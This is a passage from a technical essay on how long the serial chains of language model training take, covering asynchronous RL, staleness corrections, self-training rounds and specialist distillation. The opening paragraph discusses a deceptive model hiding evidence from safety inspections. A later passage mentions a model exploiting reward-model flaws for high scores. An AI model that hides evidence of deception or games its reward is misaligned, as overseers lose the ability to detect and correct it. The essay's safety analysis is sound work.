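That would be a reasonable risk if the inspection were meant to detect weak play at Go. It is harder to defend when the inspection is meant to detect deception, because the developer would be training more capable successors on the answers of a model that nobody has yet cleared. Hubinger argued for checking often because a deceptive model might learn to hide the evidence, and this plan gives it an extra day to do so at every level. Going back to an earlier copy helps only if the inspection catches the problem.

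## The same dependence in reinforcement learning runs

Reinforcement learning on a language model also runs in rounds, but they are much shorter. The model attempts a batch of tasks, and each complete attempt is called a *rollout*. A program or another model scores the rollouts, for example by checking the answer to a math problem or running tests on code. The trainer then updates the weights to make high-scoring rollouts more likely, and the updated model attempts the next batch.

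One such cycle often takes only minutes, but a run can include thousands, and each needs the weights from the one before. The usual algorithms assume *on-policy* data, meaning rollouts from the current model. A rollout shows how well one version's choices turned out, but a later version may choose differently. So developers can't prepare this data before the run starts, the way they can with pretraining text.

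### Waiting for the slowest rollout

In *synchronous* reinforcement learning, generation and training alternate. Training can't start until the whole batch is generated, so most of the GPUs that finish their rollouts early sit idle until the longest one is done. *Miles v0.1* (2026), which describes a training system of that name, says that this idle time takes up a large part of each batch on tasks with long texts or tool use.

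Let U be the number of updates and L the time the longest rollout in each batch takes, including scoring. (L no longer stands for the number of blocks in a network.) Each update has to wait for rollouts that could not start until the previous update was complete. Even if the updates themselves took no time, the run would take at least

U × L.

With 30-minute rollouts, 1,000 updates take 500 hours, or about 21 days, on any number of machines. Extra machines can generate more rollouts at once, but they can't make one rollout much faster, because its tokens and tool calls have to come one after another. Larger batches can reduce the number of updates, but only up to the critical batch size.

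### Letting the data grow old

A developer can shorten the chain by training on slightly old data. Suppose a rollout may be up to k updates old when the trainer uses it, and a single version of the model generates the whole rollout. The version that generates a batch must exist before the batch can start, and the batch takes L to finish. By then the trainer may have made k further updates with earlier batches, so this batch goes into update k + 1. At least L therefore passes for every k + 1 updates, and the whole run takes at least about

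U × L / (k + 1).

With k = 7, the 1,000 updates in the example need 125 periods of 30 minutes, or 62.5 hours. To get near this limit, the developer needs enough machines to generate eight batches in the time the synchronous run took for one.

Both formulas assume that every batch contains a rollout of length L. A trainer that took whatever finished first could go faster, but the model would then learn mainly from tasks with short answers. *LoongSage* (2026), which presents another training system, compares three rules for dealing with this:

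- The system starts new rollouts whenever there is room and trains on any that are finished. This sets no limit on staleness and can favor short rollouts.
- The system doesn't start a rollout that is too far ahead of the oldest one still missing. This limits staleness, but in the worst case everything waits for one slow rollout.
- The system starts rollouts freely but accepts a finished one only if it is within one batch of the oldest one still missing. This reduces the bias towards short rollouts and limits staleness indirectly.

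The bias may be small in practice. *Frontis-MA1* (2026) trained a model on machine-learning engineering tasks and let the trainer use groups of rollouts as they finished. In two representative runs, all tasks still came up almost equally often, within two steps of the median.

### Changing the weights during a rollout

Some systems use one version of the model for each rollout, but others load new weights while the model is still generating an answer. The beginning of the answer then comes from an older version than the end.

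If the staleness limit of k updates applies to a rollout's oldest token, the floor is still U × L / (k + 1). If it applies to the average age of the tokens, this lowers the floor because a rollout can span more updates. Suppose a rollout's tokens come in equal shares from 15 successive versions. When the trainer uses it, the oldest tokens are 14 updates old and the average is 7, so 15 updates can fit into one rollout. The example run would then need at least about 33 hours instead of 62.5.

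In *PipelineRL*, Piché, Kamalloo and colleagues (2025) tested how much such mixed answers differ from fresh ones. They saved a model after each optimizer step and generated answers while switching through up to 32 successive versions. The token probabilities for these answers stayed close to those of the newest model. Answers generated entirely by one old version differed more, and the difference grew with the version's age. The average age of a mixed answer's tokens therefore seems a better guide to its staleness than the age of its first token, at least for the answers of about 2,000 tokens in this test.

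### What asynchronous training gains

*Asynchronous* reinforcement learning generates rollouts and updates the weights at the same time, usually on separate machines. Piché and colleagues attribute an early version, used for training from human feedback, to Noukhovitch and colleagues. In that version, the model generated data for the next few updates while the trainer worked on the previous set, and neither could start a new set until the other had finished.

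*AReaL* (Fu, Gao and colleagues, 2025) removed this barrier. Three quarters of its GPUs generate rollouts continuously and put them into a buffer, and the rest update the model whenever the buffer holds a full batch. The system uses each rollout only once. It uses the number of rollouts already started to work out which batch a new one will join, and delays the new one if that batch is too many steps away. When new weights arrive, the system briefly stops generating, recomputes its stored intermediate results with those weights, and then continues the unfinished rollouts.

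The table compares AReaL with a synchronous version of the same system on the same number of GPUs. The two smaller models trained on mathematics and the two larger ones on programming.

| Model size (parameters) | GPUs | Training steps | Synchronous (hours) | Asynchronous (hours) | Speedup |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1.5 billion | 128 | 250 | 41.0 | 14.8 | 2.77 |
| 7 billion | 192 | 250 | 57.7 | 25.4 | 2.27 |
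| 14 billion | 256 | 80 | 48.8 | 21.9 | 2.23 |
| 32 billion | 384 | 60 | 51.1 | 31.1 | 1.64 |

The final models were about as accurate as the synchronous ones, though Fu and colleagues ran each comparison only once. The headline speedup of 2.77 times is the largest of the four speedups. The smallest model's speedup was about 2.3 times when compared with verl, a separate synchronous system.

Piché and colleagues built PipelineRL to update a model while it generates answers. After every optimizer step, the generating GPUs pause just long enough to receive the new weights, then continue the same answers and keep their stored results. In the main experiment, a 7-billion-parameter model trained on 17,000 mathematics problems for 1,000 optimizer steps, with 48 GPUs generating and 80 training. It reached the same rewards about twice as fast as the fastest stable version of alternating training,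 which made 32 updates from each set of rollouts. That baseline's speed is partly an estimate, because Piché and colleagues simulated it on fewer GPUs and scaled up the result.

The alternating version became unstable late in training with 32 updates per set and failed completely with 64. PipelineRL stayed stable although some of its tokens were about 50 updates old. By a standard measure of how useful old rollouts are to the current model, its data was about as good as data from an alternating run with 8 updates per set.

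### How learning changes with older data

Using older data reduces the minimum time needed for a given number of updates, but it can make each update less useful. Fu and colleagues measured this by varying the maximum staleness allowed for the 1.5-billion-parameter model. With fresh data only, training raised the model's score on AIME 2024, a mathematics competition, from 29.3% to 42.0%.

| Maximum staleness (steps) | Score with standard PPO (%) | Score with the corrected objective (%) |
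|---|---|---|
| 1 | 41.8 | 42.1 |
| 2 | 40.0 | 41.8 |
| 4 | 23.3 | 42.2 |
| 8 | 35.7 | 41.0 |
| 16 | 35.8 | 38.7 |
| No limit | 34.0 | 36.9 |

PPO (proximal policy optimization), a common algorithm, limits how far an update can move the model from the version that generated the data. If that version is old, the limit pulls the model back towards it. The corrected objective instead keeps the model close to a recent version, and reweights each rollout to account for the difference between that version and the older one that generated it. With this correction, using data up to 8 steps old lowered scores by at most about two points on any of the four benchmarks, but performance still suffered when there was no limit on the data's age.

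Without the correction, a limit of 4 scored much worse than a limit of 8 or 16, and worse than no training. A single bad run could explain this, so the exact point at which training breaks down is uncertain. But the general pattern has also appeared elsewhere. *An Architecture for Long-Horizon Agents* (2026) describes an AI agent that spent ten days reproducing an experiment by Hou and colleagues on training for agent tasks. At both model sizes the agent tried, uncorrected training collapsed beyond a certain staleness, while training with a similar correction remained stable.

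The harm also depends on how the old data reaches the trainer. In *The Art of Scaling Reinforcement Learning Compute for LLMs* (2025), staleness limits of 4 and 8 worked equally well in a streaming setup like PipelineRL's. This setup consistently beat alternating training with stale batches, and extrapolated learning curves suggested that it would also reach higher final performance.

By contrast, Li, Ling and colleagues (2026) found in *Where Does Staleness Accumulate?* that an 8-billion-parameter model learned more slowly in its first 400 steps as they raised the limit, and slowest with a limit of 8. These runs used only the usual clipping to correct for old data, which may be why a limit of 8 hurt more.

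Using older data can save time even if it slows learning. Suppose that allowing data up to 7 updates old means a run needs 1,500 updates instead of 1,000. With 30-minute rollouts, the run would take at least 94 hours, less than a fifth of the 500-hour minimum with fresh data. The number of updates would have to rise eightfold for the two minimums to be equal. However, if old data makes training collapse or lowers the best performance the model can reach, extra updates may not help.

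### Why corrections work only up to a point

Most corrections rely on an *importance ratio*, the probability that the current model would write a given rollout divided by the probability that the older model would. If the current model is twice as likely to write it, the trainer gives it twice the weight. This removes the bias from using old data, but as the two models drift apart, a few rollouts get very large ratios and make the updates noisy. Trainers usually cap large ratios to reduce the noise, which brings back some of the bias.

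He, Jin and colleagues (2026), in *Asynchronous LLM Post-Training*, analyzed this tradeoff for methods related to GRPO, an algorithm that compares a group of answers to the same question. With N updates of step size η, their upper bound on the average squared gradient has the form

a/(ηN) + b × η × M + c × B.

The gradient approaches zero as training converges. M is the average squared size of the estimated gradients, B is the average squared bias, and a, b and c don't depend on the delay. More updates shrink only the first term. Once a cutoff limits M, delay affects the bound through B, because older data has more ratios above the cutoff. If B stays above zero, the bound does not go to zero, however long the run is.

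To fix this, He and colleagues limit the average ratio of each group instead of every individual ratio. Suppose four answers have ratios of 0.5, 0.6, 0.7 and 2.6, and the limit is 1.2. A method that checks each answer separately would discard the fourth. The average is 1.1, so He and colleagues would keep all four unchanged. If the average were 1.5, they would multiply all four ratios by 0.8. When both models are fixed, the bias from this method disappears as groups get larger, whereas the bias from checking each answer separately can remain.

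In experiments with Qwen3 models, the method gave the best results among the stable methods when delays were large. The theory is harder to apply to systems like AReaL, since it excludes systems that select rollouts by completion time or maximum delay. The theory also bounds how far a run might still be from convergence, so it doesn't give a minimum time.

### Delay that saves no time

Li, Ling and colleagues divide a rollout's staleness into updates made while the model is writing it and updates made while the finished rollout waits for the trainer. Only the first kind helps shorten the run. A persistent queue of finished rollouts means the trainer is already working as fast as it can, so letting rollouts wait longer makes the data worse without saving time.

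The PACE method discards surplus rollouts when the queue gets too long. Discarding only the oldest would remove many long answers, which often belong to harder problems, so PACE also measures how much the model's probabilities for the beginning of an answer have changed since the model wrote it. If they have barely changed, PACE gives little weight to the time spent writing the answer.

Each update took 97.0 seconds on six GPUs with synchronous training, 26.2 with ordinary asynchronous training and 28.2 with PACE. In the main mathematics experiment, the best average score within 300 updates was 41.1% for synchronous training, 36.3% for ordinary asynchronous training and 41.3% for PACE. When the model could also run code, the corresponding scores were 45.1%, 29.2% and 47.9%. Ordinary asynchronous training would have looked best if only seconds per update had been compared.

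### Better use of GPUs and a shorter chain

The published speedups combine two effects. A system can keep its GPUs busier, which matters while GPUs are scarce, or it can reduce the time the run would take even with unlimited GPUs.

*Periodic Asynchrony* (2025) has only the first effect. Its trainer starts processing each rollout as soon as it arrives, but all the rollouts in an iteration come from the current model. If generation takes 30 minutes and training 20, overlapping them can cut an iteration from 50 minutes to a little over 30. The longest rollout still holds up the next iteration, so the floor remains U × L. *LoongSage* does use older data, and its asynchronous mode was up to 1.40 times as fast as alternating on shared GPUs, but this figure doesn't separate the two effects.

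AReaL can have both effects. Its mathematics runs allowed data up to 8 steps old, which lowers the floor by a factor of nine, but the best speedup was 2.77. The synchronous run with the smallest model took about 10 minutes per step. Even if the longest rollout had taken all of that time, the asynchronous floor would have been 1.1 minutes per step, and the asynchronous run took 3.6. The speed of the 128 GPUs therefore limited the run. Fu and colleagues found that AReaL's throughput rose almost in proportion to the number of GPUs, up to 512, so a larger cluster could probably have finished sooner.

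Piché and colleagues expect PipelineRL's advantage to shrink when compute is very plentiful, because learning speed then depends on how fast the model can generate one answer and how quickly its environment responds.

On a real cluster, a developer can also reduce L by distributing the work differently. A GPU that generates many rollouts at once produces more tokens in total, but each rollout takes longer. Li, Nie and colleagues (2026), in *Reshaping Rollout Workloads for Asynchronous RL Post-Training on Heterogeneous Accelerators*, move the longest rollouts to GPUs with fast memory and few other rollouts to generate. Each GPU finishes or hands over all its rollouts before it switches to a newer model, as the simple formula assumes. In the best case, the time taken for 95% of rollouts to finish fell by 64%. A developer with unlimited GPUs would have given every rollout these conditions anyway,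 so this method brings a real run closer to the floor but doesn't lower the floor.

### How long published runs took

*DeepSeek-R1* (2025) gives figures for a much longer chain than AReaL's. DeepSeek-R1-Zero, a reasoning model trained by reinforcement learning without human examples of reasoning, went through 10,400 updates in about 198 hours, or just over eight days, on 512 GPUs. Each generation phase produced 8,192 answers, which the trainer split into 16 batches, one per update. The run therefore had about 650 generation phases, one every 18 minutes.

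DeepSeek used the answers from each phase for 16 updates. Some of the data was therefore up to 15 updates old, but this avoided a much longer run. If the longest answer in each phase had taken ten minutes and every update had needed fresh data, generation alone would have taken 72 days.

The run still took far longer than its theoretical minimum. The longest permitted answer was 32,768 tokens for most of the run and twice that after update 8,200. Even if every phase had included an answer of maximum length, generating these answers one after another would have taken only about 16 hours at 2.2 milliseconds per token, the latency floor calculated earlier for a 120-layer model. But that speed is an ideal, and at 30 tokens per second a 32,768-token answer takes 18 minutes, as long as an entire phase. The published totals don't show whether the slowest answers or the total amount of work determined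 how long the run took.

Generation also took most of the time in the reinforcement learning stage of Olmo 3, a family of open models, according to *The Hidden Cost of Thinking* (2026). For the 32-billion-parameter model, *Olmo 3* (2025) reports that 20 groups of GPUs generated answers and 8 trained the model on them. The answers averaged 14,628 tokens.

### Longer tasks lengthen the chain

Developers increasingly use reinforcement learning to train agents, which write programs, run experiments and use other software over many turns. A longer task increases L, and the floor rises in proportion. For 1,000 updates, the floors are:

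| Longest rollout | Fresh data only | Data up to 7 updates old |
|---|---|---|
| 30 minutes | 21 days | 2.6 days |
| 4 hours | 167 days | 21 days |
| 1 day | 1,000 days | 125 days |

For comparison, a game of Go took AlphaZero well under a minute.

Steps are already slow on the machine-learning engineering tasks in *Frontis-MA1*. Over 40 matched steps, a synchronous step took 97.0 minutes on average and an asynchronous one 50.8. At these speeds, 1,000 steps would take 67 days synchronously or 35 days asynchronously. More machines could share part of this work, but the agent has to see the result of one experiment before it can decide on the next.

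Long tasks are also more likely to exceed the permitted staleness. If the trainer makes an update every five minutes, a four-hour rollout is 48 updates old when it finishes. The developer then has to update less often, accept older data, or change the weights during the rollout. A larger and more varied batch may reduce the number of updates needed, though the bound on deployment complexity limits this reduction in the worst case.

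The floor rises this steeply only if the score comes at the end of the task, as it does in AReaL. If a developer can judge an agent's first hour of work reliably, the trainer can learn from that hour while the agent continues, and L is one hour instead of a day. Partial scores are easy to produce for a program with many separate tests, but much harder for a research project, where a promising first hour may lead nowhere.

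## Language models trained in successive rounds and stages

One cycle of a reinforcement learning run may take only minutes, but developers also train language models in much longer rounds and stages, each of which needs a finished model from an earlier round or stage. These are the closest large-scale equivalents of amplify-and-distill training, and they show how much later rounds add and, occasionally, how long they take.

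### Why a round needs an amplifier

On average, a model learns nothing from training on its own unselected answers. Suppose it answers a question with A 60% of the time and B 40% of the time. Training on either answer makes that answer more likely, and the effect is larger for the rarer one. In a standard update, each A moves the model 0.4 units towards A, and each B moves it 0.6 units towards B. The average movement towards A is therefore 0.6 × 0.4 − 0.4 × 0.6, which is zero.

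*A Distribution-Matching Perspective on LLM Training Algorithms* (2026) proves in general that when a model repeatedly trains on samples from itself, its weights form a martingale, meaning that their expected value after the next step equals their current value. The weights still change at random, but on average they don't move towards better answers, however many rounds are run. If a program discards every sample of the wrong answer, B, the same update moves the model 0.24 units towards A on average. Self-training therefore needs a test, a hint, a search or other help to make the training answers better than the model's usual ones.

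### Self-training from 2022 to 2024

In STaR, which Zelikman, Wu and colleagues introduced in 2022, a model writes out its reasoning for problems with known answers. When it fails on a problem, it receives the correct answer as a hint and tries to write reasoning that leads to it. The experimenters then finetune the original pretrained model on the solutions that reach the right answer, and use the new model to write solutions for the next round. The rounds continue until performance stops improving.

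Without the hints, a model learning addition generally failed on n-digit numbers until it was good at (n − 1)-digit numbers, so it learned one length after another, much like the levels in permutation powering. With them, it learned several lengths at once, though not equally well, and reached 89.5% accuracy after 16 rounds. A known answer can thus replace an ability the model would otherwise have to learn in an earlier round, but iterated amplification is meant for tasks where nobody has the answers.

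ReST-EM, which Singh and colleagues published in 2023, also samples many solutions, keeps the correct ones and restarts training from the base model in every round. On competition mathematics, the gains shrank but continued over several rounds. On programming problems, most of the gain came in the first round and later rounds made the results worse, probably because the model overfitted a small set of problems.

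Both methods need correct answers or tests. In Self-Rewarding Language Models (2024), Yuan and colleagues used the model's own judgment instead. A 70-billion-parameter Llama 2 model wrote several answers to each prompt, graded them, and trained to prefer the ones with higher grades. Its win rate against GPT-4 Turbo on a standard comparison was 9.9% before this training, 15.4% after one round and 20.4% after two. The second round, the last in the experiment, added nearly as much as the first. However, a language model also judged the comparison, and the answers grew much longer from round to round, so some of the improvement may have been in style.

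### Whether later rounds still help

Studies from 2026 give mixed results, which seem to depend largely on whether the amplifier improves along with the model. In *Ask to Distill* (2026), a student model learned programming from a fixed teacher, with new practice questions suited to the current student in each round. The first round raised average accuracy from 29.0% to 40.5%. The next two rounds added only 0.44 points combined, perhaps because the student had already learned most of what it could easily learn from this teacher.

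*Self-Distillation Zero* (2026) tested the effect of changing the teacher. The teacher is a copy of the model that sees the student's first attempt at a problem, and whether it was correct, before writing a revision. The student learns to give the better answer without this help. With a fixed teacher, a 4-billion-parameter model stopped improving on mathematics after about 400 steps. The experimenters then replaced the teacher with the trained student, and a second phase of training added at least 3 percentage points without signs of leveling off. The two phases could not have run in parallel because the first produced the teacher for the second. The result supports the idea that a new round can bring improvements that more training in the old one cannot, although the experimenters replaced the teacher only once.

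*The Verifier is the Curriculum* (2026) reports the largest gains from repeated rounds. In it, a model wrote programs and trained on those that passed a strict test of whether they launched cleanly. On 25 tasks from families held out of training, 8.8% of its programs passed before the first round and 42.2% after the third. The first round added 4.9 percentage points, and the next two together added nearly six times as much. The pass rate rose in every round with each of three random seeds.

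By round 2, however, the model could already solve every task at least once in 32 attempts. After that, only the success rate of single attempts improved, so the rounds mostly taught the model to do directly what it could already do by searching.

Looking only at the best of several attempts can hide this kind of progress. *K-OPSD* (2026) repeatedly trained three models to read construction drawings, giving them hints on prompts where all their attempts had failed. In every round, each of the two larger models solved 88 to 91 of the 121 training prompts without a hint. The smallest solved 85, then 80, then 90. These counts suggest a plateau, but they don't measure whether single attempts became more reliable.

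Other gains faded after a few rounds. *Progress-Aware Distillation for Mitigating Stagnation in Small Language Model Agents* (2026) reports mathematics scores for a 3-billion-parameter model over four rounds:

| Training completed | Accuracy (%) | Change (points) |
|---|---|---|
| Supervised finetuning | 55.5 | – |
| Round 1 | 58.6 | +3.1 |
| Round 2 | 61.2 | +2.6 |
| Round 3 | 62.1 | +0.9 |
| Round 4 | 61.0 | −1.1 |

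Each round needed new attempts from the current student and another training run, so the total work grew roughly in proportion to the number of rounds. The experimenters concluded that one or two rounds gave the best balance.

In some methods, training the student also improves the amplifier. *On-Policy Self-Training* (2026) uses one family of weights to write problems, check them and teach the student. Its teacher is a running average of the student's weights, like the averaged copy of X that Christiano and colleagues used for stability. In *LoOPSD* (2026), the amplifier is the model with some of its layers repeated. After each distillation, the method searches the new model for layers worth repeating. It stops when a validation test finds that repeating layers no longer improves the answers, which leaves nothing to distill, or after a set number of rounds.

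### Llama 3 and DeepSeek-R1

Developers of large models combine self-training with human judgments and reinforcement learning. After pretraining Llama 3, Meta ran six rounds of further training, called *post-training*. In each round, people compared answers from the latest models, and Meta used their preferences to train a reward model. Meta then sampled 10 to 30 answers per prompt from the best model so far and used the reward model to select one. It finetuned on the selected answers and other data, then trained the model directly on the human preferences.

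The amplifier here is repeated sampling with a judge. Models trained in earlier rounds produce both the sampled answers and the answers people compare, so each round depends on the ones before it. More GPUs can speed up the sampling and finetuning, but people can't compare a new model's answers until it has been trained.

DeepSeek alternated between two kinds of training. *DeepSeek-R1* describes a sequence of four stages:

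1. Finetuning on thousands of examples of readable, conversational reasoning.
2. Reinforcement learning with rewards for correct answers and for keeping to one language.
3. Sampling answers from the resulting model, filtering them, and finetuning on those that passed, together with other material such as writing tasks.
4. More reinforcement learning, for 1,700 updates, with rewards for reasoning, helpfulness and harmlessness.

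The third stage distills the second, since it trains on reasoning examples that the model could produce only after reinforcement learning. Filtering also makes these examples better than the model's ordinary output. At DeepSeek-R1-Zero's average speed, the fourth stage would take about 32 hours.

DeepSeek used preference rewards only in the last 400 updates of that stage. With more updates, the model could learn to exploit flaws in the reward model and get high scores without giving better answers. A fixed reward model can therefore limit useful training even when time and hardware are plentiful. Collecting new preferences in every round, as Meta does, addresses this problem but adds human work to the chain.

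### Twelve specialists and one merger

Training one model on many skills at once has its own problems. Each skill gets only a small share of every batch, and improving one can make another worse. Several developers now train a separate specialist for each skill and distill all the specialists into one model. A detailed example is Solar Open 2, a 250-billion-parameter model from the South Korean company Upstage. The *Solar Open 2 Technical Report* (2026) divides its post-training into four stages:

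1. Supervised finetuning on reasoning and agent tasks.
2. Reinforcement learning on a broad set of tasks with checkable answers, mostly in science and mathematics.
3. Training of twelve specialists in parallel, each with its own supervised finetuning and reinforcement learning.
4. Distillation of the twelve specialists into one student.

Of the twelve specialists, three cover reasoning, five cover work with tools and software, and four cover behavior such as following instructions, safety and declining to answer when unsure. The amplifier is a further training run for each skill, rather than a larger search for each answer. The set of specialists is better than the general model but would be impractical to use as a product.

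The last stage is called *multi-teacher on-policy distillation*. The student writes its own answer to a prompt, and the specialist responsible for that kind of prompt calculates, at every position, how likely it would have been to write each possible next token. The student then adjusts its probabilities to be closer to the specialist's. Upstage measures the difference at each position by the *reverse KL divergence*,

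Σ p(v) × log(p(v)/q(v)),

where p(v) is the student's probability for token v, q(v) is the specialist's, and the sum covers all 196,608 tokens in the vocabulary. If the student gives two tokens 50% each and the specialist gives them 90% and 10%, the divergence is about 0.51. It is zero when they agree.

This provides much more information than a score for the whole answer. An answer of 10,000 tokens gives 10,000 comparisons with the specialist, so Upstage needs only one answer per prompt and no separate reward. Ordinary finetuning on the specialists' answers would be simpler, but Upstage argues that the student would get no guidance in situations its own mistakes lead to. Upstage does give up a chance for the student to surpass the specialists, since it trains the student only to match them.

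Solar Open 2 also has a partial warm start from the previous generation, although its design is different. Upstage copied 2.3% of the weights from Solar Open 1, mainly parts that had kept the same shape, and initialized the rest randomly. In a test on a slightly smaller model, this cut the text needed to reach a certain loss from 21.5 billion tokens to 12.6 billion. But the full pretraining run used about 12 trillion tokens, so the test covered less than the first 0.2% of that length and doesn't establish that the copied weights save days by the end.

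### How parallel specialists shorten the chain

The dependencies in Solar Open 2 form a line that splits into twelve branches and joins again. Supervised finetuning comes before general reinforcement learning, which comes before the specialists. The merger has to wait for all of them. With enough machines, the calendar time is

general training + slowest specialist + merger.

Suppose each specialist takes 5 days to train on one cluster and the merger takes 3. Training twelve skills one after another on that cluster would take 60 days. With twelve clusters, the specialists could train in parallel and then be merged, for a total of 8 days. A thirteenth specialist on its own cluster would add work but no time, unless it was slower than the others. However, a developer with only one fully used cluster would need 63 days, 60 for the specialists in any order and 3 for the merger.

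The merger is itself a chain of updates, because the student's answers must come from a recent version of the student. Upstage shortens each update by running the specialists on separate machines. If they shared the student's GPUs, each update would have to wait while the system removed the student, loaded a specialist and scored the answers. Adding specialists hardly increases the computation for scoring, because only one of them scores each answer.

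The merger may not need such a chain. *Strong Starts, Simple Recipes* (2026), which combines five specialists in text and images, cites an experiment in which carefully tuned finetuning on the teachers' answers did as well as on-policy distillation. If this holds for large models, the specialists could write all the training answers in parallel, and the merger would be an ordinary finetuning run. In the same experiment, merging the specialists' weights, which takes hardly any time, recovered most of the gains. But according to *Branch and Consolidate* (2026), the gains from merging weights are less reliable in large language models, so it uses merged weights only as a starting point for distillation.

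Xiaomi's *MiMo-V2-Flash Technical Report* (2026) gives scores before and after a similar merger. The student matched or beat the best teacher on 8 of 12 benchmarks. On a test of fixing software bugs, its score rose from 67.8% to 73.4%, close to the teacher's 74.2%. On a web-search test it gained only 2.9 points out of a possible 9.2, and its creative-writing score fell by 3.9. One merger can therefore pass on most of the specialists' improvements, but some skills may need another attempt.

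The pattern has become common. In *DeepSeek-V4*, on-policy distillation replaced the mixed-task reinforcement learning stage, and *DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash* (2026) keeps on-policy distillation after reinforcement learning. *Motif 3* (2026) uses seven specialists and *Micius-Flash* (2026) uses four. The *Beam Model Technical Report* (2026) describes only two, one for reasoning and agent tasks and the other for helpfulness, safety and conversation, and notes that developers can evaluate each separately before the merger. Inspecting the specialists for safety in parallel takes no longer than inspecting one, which helps if inspections are slow. The merged model would still need its own inspection, because its behavior may differ from that of any specialist.

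### A second cycle in Nemotron 3 Ultra

Xiaomi suggested that the merged student could be the starting point for better specialists, whose skills would then be merged again. NVIDIA did this in *Nemotron 3 Ultra* (2026). After general training, it distilled a first set of specialists into the student. It then trained more specialists from the merged student and ran a second merger, which also reused teachers from the first cycle. The scores are percentages, except on GDPval, a test of office work.

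| Benchmark | Before merging | After cycle 1 | After cycle 2 | Specialist |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Terminal Bench (command-line tasks) | 44.5 | 50.8 | 54.0 | 50.0 |
| GDPval | 28.9 | 46.7 | 46.7 | 49.5 |
| SWE-Bench Verified (software bugs) | 65.8 | 70.1 | 71.7 | 72.5 |
| BrowseComp (web search) | 31.0 | 41.0 | 44.4 | 51.0 |
| LiveCodeBench (programming) | 87.4 | 90.0 | 89.0 | 92.4 |
| HLE (expert questions) | 25.6 | 25.9 | 26.7 | 32.1 |

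Across the eleven benchmarks that NVIDIA reported, the first cycle added 8.1 points on average and the second added 1.2. The second gain was smaller on nine. In another comparison, NVIDIA treats differences of up to one point as noise, and by that standard six of the second cycle's eleven changes could be noise. But comparing the cycles doesn't isolate the effect of repetition, because they used different sets of teachers. The second cycle helped on Terminal Bench, where the student finished 4 points ahead of its specialist.

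NVIDIA also tried to save time by developing the student and many of the specialists in parallel, so they learned from different examples and wrote in different ways. The student's answers could differ so much from a specialist's own that the specialist's guidance was unreliable. NVIDIA had to add a short warm-up before the merger, in which the student trained on some of the specialists' examples. The GDPval score rose from 28.9 to 46.7 with the warm-up, and to 35.3 without it. Starting the specialists early therefore allowed more overlap but added a brief step that had to finish before the merger could begin.

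For the later *Nemotron 3.5 Super and Lightning* (2026), NVIDIA started the Super model's specialists and the student from the same checkpoint, taken after 120 steps of reinforcement learning. This keeps the specialists and the student more alike, but no specialist can start training until that checkpoint is ready. The distillation again had two successive stages.

The warm-up hardly helped on HLE, where the student closed only 17% of the gap to its teacher. The teacher had learned from a large set of solutions written by another company's model, DeepSeek-V4-Pro. According to NVIDIA, the student rarely attempted the kind of reasoning in those solutions, so feedback on its own attempts couldn't teach it. Further cycles of the same kind might not close the gap either.

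When NVIDIA mixed complete agent tasks with ordinary questions, training was inefficient because completion times varied widely. For most agent tasks, the student therefore practiced only one turn at a time. This keeps long tasks from delaying the merger, although NVIDIA leaves open whether complete tasks would have given better results.

### Breadth is easier to parallelize than depth

The table compares the longest chain of training stages in four of these systems, counting each specialist's training as one stage.

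| Model | What improves the answers | What the next model learns from | Stages or rounds in sequence | Published duration |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3 | Sampling, a reward model and people | Selected answers and human preferences | 6 rounds | None per round |
| DeepSeek-R1 | Reinforcement learning and filtering | Filtered answers | 4 stages | About 80 hours on 512 GPUs in total |
| Solar Open 2 | Training of twelve specialists | Specialists' token probabilities | 4 stages | None per stage |
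| Nemotron 3 Ultra | Training of more than ten specialists | Specialists' token probabilities | 6 stages | None per cycle |

DeepSeek's 80 hours show that several dependent stages of training can fit into less than four days, at least when programs can check most of the answers. The figure doesn't include the separate run for DeepSeek-R1-Zero or measure how long DeepSeek spent preparing the data or deciding what to do next.

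None of these systems gives a direct estimate of how many rounds iterated amplification would need. Their specialists can train in parallel because skills such as programming and declining to answer depend little on each other. Training specialists in parallel would not help with a skill that has many dependent levels. In permutation powering, for example, a specialist for powers 8–15 would need a model that could already compute powers 4–7. NVIDIA's specialists were not all independent either. Its competitive programming teacher started from the finished general reasoning teacher and gained another 2.4 points on LiveCodeBench.

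The small number of rounds is also weak evidence that a few rounds are enough. Developers stop when another round isn't worth running or when it is time to release the model. Most of the tasks also come with tests, known answers or a trained judge, so the model doesn't have to build its standard for a good answer from its own earlier answers. Gains that fade after two rounds of mathematics problems are weak evidence about a task with dozens of levels, where the model may need many rounds before it can learn the later levels.

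Comparing one released model with the next doesn't help much either. *DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash* attributes essentially all of its gains to better data and training environments, with no new training algorithm. Developers can prepare many of these improvements before the previous model is finished, so they need not lengthen the chain of dependent steps.

Other improvements do have to wait for people to study a finished model. NVIDIA trained its chat specialist in several iterations. After each one, its researchers tested the model for weaknesses and collected data to correct them.

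## Calendar time compared, and what a delay costs a developer

Pretraining, reinforcement learning and amplify-and-distill training each contain a chain of steps that must run one after another, however many machines are available. The table uses figures from the earlier examples.

| | Pretraining | Reinforcement learning | Amplify-and-distill |
|---|---|---|---|
| Serial unit | Optimizer step | Update using rollouts from a recent model | Round |
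| Usual number of units | Hundreds of thousands to a few million | Dozens to about 10,000 | 2 to 16 in published work on language models |
| What limits each unit's duration | Arithmetic today, delays between GPUs on a vastly larger cluster | The longest rollout | The slowest amplified answer and any safety check |
| What can overlap | All the computation on one batch, and preparing later data | Rollouts and updates, up to a staleness limit | All the answers in a round, and part of the next round if no check separates them |

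Amplify-and-distill has the fewest units because each one is large. A round can contain a whole reinforcement learning run, as it did when Upstage trained its specialists.

The rounds usually start from a pretrained model, so their time adds to the time for pretraining. In the earlier example, pretraining took 34 days and ten rounds took about 15, so the developer had to wait about 49 days for both. Reinforcement learning also comes after pretraining, so the delay from using rounds depends on what a rival would do at the same stage.

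### Scarce and abundant compute

Suppose two developers each pretrain a model for 34 days on 16,384 GPUs, then have 15 days of further training to do on the same cluster. One splits the further training into ten rounds and the other does it in a single stage. Adding GPUs would speed up all of this work, but each round or stage also has a fixed minimum time that more GPUs can't shorten. If that minimum is an hour, it would be enough to generate the amplified answers, update the weights and run some automated tests, while a week would give a team of people time to study the model.

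The table gives the total time, including pretraining, on this cluster and on one a hundred times as large.

| GPUs | Fixed time per round or stage | Single stage | Ten rounds |
|---|---|---|---|
| 16,384 | 1 hour | 49.0 days | 49.4 days |
| 16,384 | 1 week | 56 days | 119 days |
| 1.6 million | 1 hour | 13 hours | 22 hours |
| 1.6 million | 1 week | 7.5 days | 70.5 days |

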